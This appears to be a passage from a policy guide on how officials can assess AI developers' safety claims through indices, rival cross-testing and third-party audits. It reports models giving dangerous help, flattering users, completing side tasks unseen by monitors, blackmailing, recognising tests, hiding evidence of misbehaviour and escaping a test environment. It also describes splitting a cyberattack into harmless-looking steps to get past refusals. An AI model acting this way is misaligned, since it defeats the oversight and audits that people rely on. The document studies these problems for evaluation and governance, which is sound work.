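Several organisations already compare developers against common lists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any given company became more secretive. It is even weaker evidence that their models became more dangerous. A company can earn a point for disclosing a practice that an official would consider inadequate.

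The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to grade safety itself, but reviewers for the July 2026 edition had to rely on public data and what the companies told them. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, they graded six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and gave no company an A in any of them. Four of the nine companies, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's survey. If neither replied, reviewers could have trouble telling a company with good private practices from one with none.

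Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models that users can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because outsiders can test a downloaded model without permission, and a grade based on documents may give too little credit for that. But they can't learn from the model what Mistral tested before release, which results worried it or how it decided to go ahead. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

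Under the unravelling argument, Mistral's failure to answer is a bad sign only if a good grade from this institute would benefit the company. A company that doesn't expect its customers to read the index has little reason to spend staff time on the survey, whatever its answers would be. If it left the same questions blank in a bid for a government contract, it would be giving up money, and the official reviewing the bid could draw a much stronger conclusion. Scorecards are therefore most useful for finding questions to ask a supplier. An official who sees a low grade should find out which items produced it and ask the company about them.

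### When rivals would expose each other

Officials might also learn what a developer leaves out from its competitors. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the decision-maker can verify the information the parties supply.

Suppose two developers compete for one contract. Developer A has a safety score of 30 and developer B has 45, where higher is safer. The official naively assumes that a developer scores 50 if nothing is disclosed about it, so both stay quiet, look equally safe, and have an equal chance of winning. Now suppose each can prove the other's score. B gains by revealing A's 30, and A can answer by revealing B's 45. The official then knows both scores and picks the safer supplier. This requires the official to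 believe what the developers prove, but not to know anything about AI or suspect either company.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can reduce or even remove a decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, competition is not generally enough to bring out the relevant information for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition at all, because unravelling leads the parties to disclose what they know. In some settings, only competition combined with scepticism is enough.

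The example no longer holds if both developers have the same fault. Suppose a simple trick defeats the safeguards of both, so that their true scores are 10 and 25. B is already ahead and gains nothing by mentioning the trick. If A mentions it, the agency may buy from neither. Competition still helps the official pick the better supplier, but it doesn't reveal that both are poor.

For this reason rivals are more useful to a buyer than to a regulator. When two companies bid for one contract, each gains if the other loses. But when a regulator decides how strict to be with models in general, both may prefer a lenient standard. A developer might still welcome restrictions on a competitor's model, but it has to consider that the regulator may next apply the same reasoning to the developer's own model.

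Rivals also can't see a developer's failed internal tests, safeguards in development or reasons for a release decision. They can use the public version of a model only if its supplier allows it, and that access can end. In August 2026 OpenAI moved to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI later reversed the plan under an agreement with stronger protections on how the models and their outputs can be used, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Because rivals see so little, an official shouldn't take their silence about a developer as a sign that it has nothing to hide.

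### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The best test of how well competing developers can assess each other's safety took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models so that the other could complete the tests.

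*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main part, an automated tester built on Claude played users in difficult situations, and a Claude model scored the behaviour. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

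GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for recipes for improvised bombs, advice on attacking sporting events or help buying nuclear materials online. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 helped with some of these requests but resisted more. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, and at times they encouraged users who seemed delusional.

Several findings went against Anthropic's interest. Its report's summary rated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. In tests of whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, though Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the models' general ability under the test set-up. The summary doesn't always match the body of the report, which lists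 o4-mini among the OpenAI models that did worse on many measures. An official who read only the summary would therefore think better of o4-mini than the evidence supports.

OpenAI (2025) ran tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- *Conflicting instructions.* The Claude models did best of all at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
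- *Jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. On one of the two tests, however, OpenAI's staff read through many of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap.
- *False statements.* With no access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's models answered far more of them, getting more right and more wrong. On one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the Claude models.
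- *Scheming*, meaning that a model acts against its instructions or lies about what it did. OpenAI ran 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

Neither company claimed a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its scheming scenarios around the weaknesses of its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude.

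The exercise gave officials evidence they would not otherwise have had, because a company with detailed knowledge of the technology published specific faults in a competitor's products. OpenAI replied that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so outsiders learned more from the findings than OpenAI did. Anthropic also disclosed at least one weakness the companies shared, reporting sycophancy in its own models as well as OpenAI's.

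Even so, the exercise was more cooperative than the contest Milgrom and Roberts describe. The companies agreed to take part, chose their own tests and exchanged results before publication. Each knew that the other was writing about it, which gave both a reason to be polite, and no contract depended on the outcome. Criticism from a willing partner is still credible, because the partner had little to gain by exaggerating, but its praise and omissions deserve less weight than they would if the two had been competing for a sale.

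The timing also limited what officials could do with the results. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out, so an official deciding whether to clear GPT-5 would have learned only about its predecessors.

### What has happened since

Joint safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic didn't become routine. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* (2025), Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, nonetheless hoped such testing would become a "regular practice".

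In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a second attempt. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercially available models and keep none of the data, and wrote that negotiations were continuing. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The two accounts conflict on whether talks were continuing, but neither reports a signed agreement. Since the terms covered only models already on the market, testing under a signed deal would have come after release, as it did in the first exercise.

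Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Cooperation may make the models safer, and it could help each company see the others' problems. But companies that rely on each other's goodwill have less reason to report those problems to officials.

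A buyer can use the rivalry between developers without waiting for them to agree on access. Before the bid deadline, it can ask each bidder which tests the others should have to report, then add the good suggestions to the list required of every bidder. Bidders will tend to propose tests that they pass and expect their competitors to fail, but with several bidders these biases partly offset each other. If a bidder accuses a competitor of a specific fault, the buyer should ask for the prompts and settings that reproduce it and give the competitor a chance to reply, since an accusation that nobody can check is weak evidence. For faults that all the bidders share, the buyer has to ask people with nothing to lose by reporting them, such as academic researchers, security testers and existing customers.

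## What an audit can and cannot establish

An auditor working inside a company can check much of what its rivals and customers never see. Officials often see the result described in a bid or system card only as "independently audited", which leaves out nearly everything they need to know.

### Reading the report in order

Evaluating an audit starts with identifying the exact claim it examined. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review covers one section of one risk report, so a buyer can't use it to judge how well Anthropic protects customer records.

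An audit's conclusions are also limited to the systems and versions it covers. This review applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, not to any more capable successor. The version of the developer's document matters too. In March METR (2026) published two reviews of a separate Anthropic report on sabotage risk, one for the text of 11 February and one for the text it received on 3 March.

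The access section of an audit report shows what the auditor could not have found. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only external investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Their answers may all be correct and still miss problems that those questions did not cover.

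Readers can check an audit's methods to see whether the auditor ran its own tests, repeated the developer's or only read documents, and whether it gathered the evidence for the audit. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately and noted that it had not collected its measurements of the model's abilities specifically for the review.

An audit's period of validity should depend on events as well as dates. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and the changes that would require a new assessment. METR (2026) promised a further review if Anthropic's public text changed in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. Some claims also cover future models within a stated scope, as did the one examined in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk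 Report* (2025), so a reader has to work out whether today's model falls within that scope.

An audit's conclusion is best read last, and in the auditor's own words. METR did not think Anthropic's section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion, yet Anthropic could truthfully tell a customer that METR had reviewed it. METR was judging the argument, so the conclusion could still be true. An auditor who writes "we found no evidence of" a danger is also making a much weaker claim than one who writes "we reproduced the company's tests and got the same results".

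### Four levels of assurance

The table below sets out Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are estimates that they call highly uncertain, and the last column gives their expectations as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Likely to miss | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
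| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
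| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to find deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

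Passing an audit can raise both the chance that a developer is sound and the chance that it is deceiving its auditors. In the running example, 90 of 100 sound developers and 30 of 100 unsound ones pass. Suppose 20 of the unsound developers deceive their auditors and the other 80 are careless, and that all 20 deceivers and ten of the careless pass. A passing developer still has a 75% chance of being sound, but the chance that it is a deceiver rises from 10% (20 in 200) to 17% (20 in 120), because the audit has removed most of the careless ones. Repeating the same kind of audit helps only a little. Even if a second audit failed every remaining careless developer and passed all the others, 90 of the 110 left would be sound, or 82%. Where a developer has a strong motive to deceive, an official gains more from a different kind of check, such as protected reports from employees, than from another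 AAL-1 audit.

No audit published by early November 2026 appears to claim AAL-2 or above. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first at AAL-1. METR has since listed further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but the list doesn't include an assurance level for any of this work. The broadest candidate for AAL-2 is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered more than released products, as an AAL-2 audit should, but its assessment window was only four weeks.

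When an audit doesn't state its level, officials have to infer it from the audit's duration and the access the auditors had. Compliance with AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, isn't enough to establish the level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems.

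Deeper access to a model helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported the model's answer to some other input. The auditor needed access to one internal layer to catch lies by four language models, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

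The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to the largest models. An official can still use the results to negotiate. If a developer refuses internal access for a discrimination audit, the official can ask for many more queries instead. More queries are a poor substitute for internal access when the audit is meant to determine whether the developer or its model is honest.

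### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sees a narrower role for outsiders. It says they can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing methods and reasoning, and can test robustness with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's staff, as when biologists are brought in to design an internal test. This extra help may well make a model safer, but it doesn't give an official an independent finding, so a system card that lists outside experts should explain what they did.

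The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but doesn't replace it. Its developers choose when assessors come in and how deep the assessment goes, and they give assessors the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, choose their own methods and widen the scope when something looks wrong. The Forum has reasonable grounds for caution, since qualified assessors are scarce and a leak could be serious. But a developer that sets the depth of an assessment also limits what an official can learn from it, regardless of who chose and paid the assessor.

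The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. Reviewers who only read documents learn how the developer designed the safeguards, which may differ from how they operate. Replication can expose errors in how the developer ran a test, but it seldom matches the original conditions exactly.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

An audit's conclusion about a company can be wrong even if its findings about everything it examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

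An audit of a developer's safest system does not establish that its other systems are safe. A developer runs many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so an audit confined to OpenAI's public chatbot would have missed them. Government buyers face a more common version of this problem when a supplier presents an audit of its consumer product but sells the agency a customised version.

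After an audit, a developer can loosen a filter, rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new tool without changing the model. An assistant that was safe when it could only answer questions may not be safe once it can send email. Developers can also miss problems in their own filters. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had not noticed earlier.

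An audit of a model alone can underestimate or overestimate the risk of the system built around it. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks outright, yet complete every step when software breaks the job into dozens of small technical tasks, because none of them looks harmful alone. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low.

A developer can secure its product by checking customers' identities, limiting their requests and watching for abuse, yet leave the servers that store its models poorly protected. A thief who copies a model can run it without any of those safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

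A company-wide audit guards against all four errors, but it is harder to do precisely. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a system or several agents involves many more sources of variance than testing a model. A buyer of one product in one configuration may therefore learn more from a narrow audit of that configuration, with a separate check on the supplier's security. A regulator deciding whether a developer can manage a dangerous model needs a company-wide audit.

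### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose an auditor attacks a model's safeguards 300 times and they hold every time. If the safeguards really fail at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. At any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such audits would find at least one failure, so when an audit finds none, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so an auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower it to one in 10,000.

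A 1% failure rate is high for a widely used product. It would mean 10,000 failures in a million attempts, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred rewordings of one trick in English are closer to one independent trial than to 300, and they reveal little about whether a patient attacker could succeed with a different trick in another language. An official should ask how the auditor chose the attempts before asking how many there were.

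An audit that finds no failures can be weaker evidence of soundness than a larger audit that finds one. Suppose a sound developer's safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts and an unsound developer's fail once in 500. The sound developer has a 97% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and the unsound one has a 55% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so a clean result raises a 50% estimate that the developer is sound to only 64%. If the auditor instead runs 3,000 trials and finds exactly one failure, the same 50% estimate rises to 94%, because that result has a 22% chance with the sound developer and a 1.5% chance with the unsound one, a ratio of about 15. Under a rule that any failure disqualifies a supplier, officials would reject the developer with stronger evidence of soundness, and developers would learn to commission small tests.

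### When models recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments published in 2025 by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that cast doubt on this. Models from several developers resorted to acts such as blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and models could distinguish tests from real deployment.

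Suppose a model recognises 180 of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 120 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations rises from 1% to 2.5%. If it recognises all 300, the absence of failures shows only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.

The rate at which one model recognises that it is being tested, measured on one set of tests, can't be applied to other models or tests, so an official needs the auditor's own figure for the model under review. Auditors can count how often the model's written reasoning refers to the possibility of being in a test. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without referring to it. Auditors can also compare the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour on tasks made to look like ordinary use.

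A developer can also undermine a test, deliberately or not, by training the model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's material without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in their tests to help detect later whether a model was trained on them. Records of a model's actions need protection too. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued for treating the tools used to observe them as critical to security. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore check whether the model could have altered them.

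### Whether tests of behaviour can ever be enough

Seth and Sankarapu argue that the problem goes deeper than badly designed tests. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and standards adopted between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists the early stages of a loss of human control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers and auditors mostly supply evidence about the model's outputs.
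3. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.
4. Tests of behaviour therefore can't verify that a hidden objective is absent, however well somebody runs them.
5. Evidence from inside the model could help, but the methods are immature and independent verifiers lack the access to use them.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu classified 21 laws, standards and other instruments by the access their evidence seems to presume, but checked only four against the primary legal text. They also accept that a developer can comply through documents and its own attestations. California's law, for instance, doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. The danger is that officials will mistake compliance for such proof.

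The third premise holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but if concealment sometimes fails, tests provide evidence. A model that revealed its objective in one trial out of 100, on average, would have only a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without revealing it. A clean run of 300 would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of no hidden objective. But nobody knows how often a capable model would reveal its objective, so an official can't put much trust in any such number.

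The argument also leaves a large role for ordinary testing. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to set bounds on bias and robustness. An auditor who gets a model to write working attack software has shown that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the auditor may have used poor prompts or the model may have held back.

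Evidence from a model's internal activity looks promising on some measures. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors reading this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But when deception is rare, even that error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If ten responses in 10,000 were deceptive, the detector would flag nearly all of them, along with about 100 honest ones. Goyal and colleagues also report that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, and that deeper access did not always improve results on types absent from their auditors' training. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that internal evidence could also create false confidence. They propose a voluntary pilot in which three separate kinds of internal evidence must agree, though they think full tests on the largest models are not yet feasible.

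The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that an official needs to know whether a model can do serious harm where people will use it, and seldom needs to know whether it has a hidden objective. Controls can limit that harm whatever the model's objective. For example, a benefits agency might let a model draft payment decisions but give it no means of sending money. An auditor can then test whether the restriction holds, which is much easier than determining what the model would do without it. Seth and Sankarapu answer that controls limit the risk only while they hold, and that laws often concern the model itself. Their answer matters little to an agency that sets its own restrictions and can check them, but much more to a regulator considering a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because anyone who downloads it can remove the controls.

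## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor with enough time and access can still write a misleading report if it would lose a client by writing an accurate one. The best evidence on how often auditors do this and what stops them comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off those that filed false reports, and let no firm audit the same factory more than three years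 running. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

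Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, but 59% were over it when re-checked. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

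Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. A few extreme readings at factories under the old system inflate that figure, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Factories had reason to take an honest report seriously. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of them, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far over the limit.

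Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks the readings, and re-checks do little if the auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Some false reporting continued under the full reform, with auditors placing 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

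Research on credit ratings gives weaker evidence for the same concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern fits an agency that shades its ratings to keep clients, but the study wasn't an experiment, and companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways.

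### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that the same auditor can report truthfully or falsely depending on who hires it and whether anyone repeats its work. Officials should therefore look at the terms of an audit even if the auditor has an excellent reputation. In Gujarat, false reports remained common for years even though certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off existed on paper.

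The remedies are harder to copy in AI audits. A second team can measure the soot from a chimney with the same instruments and compare the two readings. An evaluator can likewise repeat a count of how often a model gave dangerous answers, if the developer has kept that version of the model. But it is harder to re-check a judgement that a company's safety management is adequate.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the 473 factories. Andrew Freedman told NPR that the AI field has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and that fewer can test any particular danger. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI.

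AI evaluators are often tied to developers by access and personal relationships rather than money. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. A central fund would not change any of this, because METR would still need developers to give it access. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in systems assurance, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. An official who rejected every auditor with such ties might have nobody left to hire, so it is more practical to have auditors disclose their ties in writing and to include someone without ties on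 the team.

### What auditor shopping does to a pass

A developer that chooses its own auditors can hire several and publish only the best result, just as it can retry a failed test. In the running example, 90% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones pass any one audit. If each developer commissions three independent audits, an unsound developer has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing all three, and so a 66% chance of having at least one pass to publish. For a sound developer, that chance is 99.9%. The likelihood ratio of a published pass drops from 3 to about 1.5, and the pass raises the official's estimate that a developer is sound from 50% to 60%, rather than to 75%.

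The official would learn far more from the full set of results:

| Passes out of three | Chance for a sound developer | Chance for an unsound developer | Official's estimate that the developer is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | Under 1% |

A developer that passed one audit and failed two can publish the same favourable report as one that passed all three, although the first has a 6% chance of being sound and the second has a 96% chance. Before relying on an audit, an official should ask the developer for a signed list of every audit it began in the past two years, including those it cancelled, and for permission to confirm the list with the auditors. A developer that passed all three audits has good reason to agree, since the list would set it apart from those that failed some.

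Developers can shop for a lenient auditor without failing any audits. Suppose an official thinks a developer is 50% likely to be sound. A sound developer has a 90% chance of passing with any of three auditors, but the auditors pass unsound developers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. If the official assigns the auditor at random, a pass raises the estimate to 75%. If every developer picks the most lenient auditor, a pass raises it to only 64%. A list of each developer's audits wouldn't reveal this, because each developer commissioned only one, so the official also needs to know how often that auditor has failed developers.

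### The dispute over who controls the report

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. As of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

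Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

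The contracts matter more than these statements. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, it can remove a damaging finding without any formal right to edit. Anthropic's approval right raises a separate problem because it applies to new firms, whose short records give an official little evidence of whether they would resist pressure.

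Developers have a serious case for some control. Evaluators who work inside a company may see its source code and training methods, and the company can't recover a secret once a rival has it. Technology companies routinely impose similar confidentiality terms on the firms they work with. Disclosing the details of a safeguard's weakness before the developer has fixed it could also help attackers.

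The precautions under discussion could weaken the audits. One is to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators, which may make staff less willing to describe problems frankly. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make an evaluator more dependent on its one client and hinder comparisons between companies, such as METR's pilot assessment of four developers. Barring individuals, rather than whole organisations, from moving between rival developers' files would protect secrets with less damage to the audits.

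In September evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Claims of retaliation are hard to judge from outside. For example, OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers doesn't by itself show which side of their dispute is right. An official who wants to use evidence from dismissed researchers should ask both sides for records made before the dismissal.

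### How OpenAI's comments changed a report

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face shows how a developer can influence a report without dictating its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the work grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

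OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions and that they stood by their findings, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsher process might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

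That worry is reasonable, since no law required OpenAI to give the researchers access. But it means officials should treat the report's criticisms as a minimum. The conclusions may be accurate, but the emphasis may be gentler than it would have been if the researchers had been sure of access next time. They deserve credit for disclosing the changes, because most readers of an audit never learn that the developer commented on a draft.

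Softening a report's wording can do as much harm as shopping for an auditor. Suppose developers could get auditors to tone down half of all failing reports until they read like passes. Then 95 of 100 sound developers and 65 of 100 unsound ones would appear to pass, and an apparent pass would raise an official's estimate that a developer is sound from 50% to only 59%. An official who can see both the final report and the last draft written before the developer commented avoids most of this harm.

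### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. NPR reported that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Faculty's staff may well intend to report whatever they find, but Accenture could lose sales if Faculty published something alarming about the product. An official should therefore ask who at Accenture can overrule or reassign the evaluation team.

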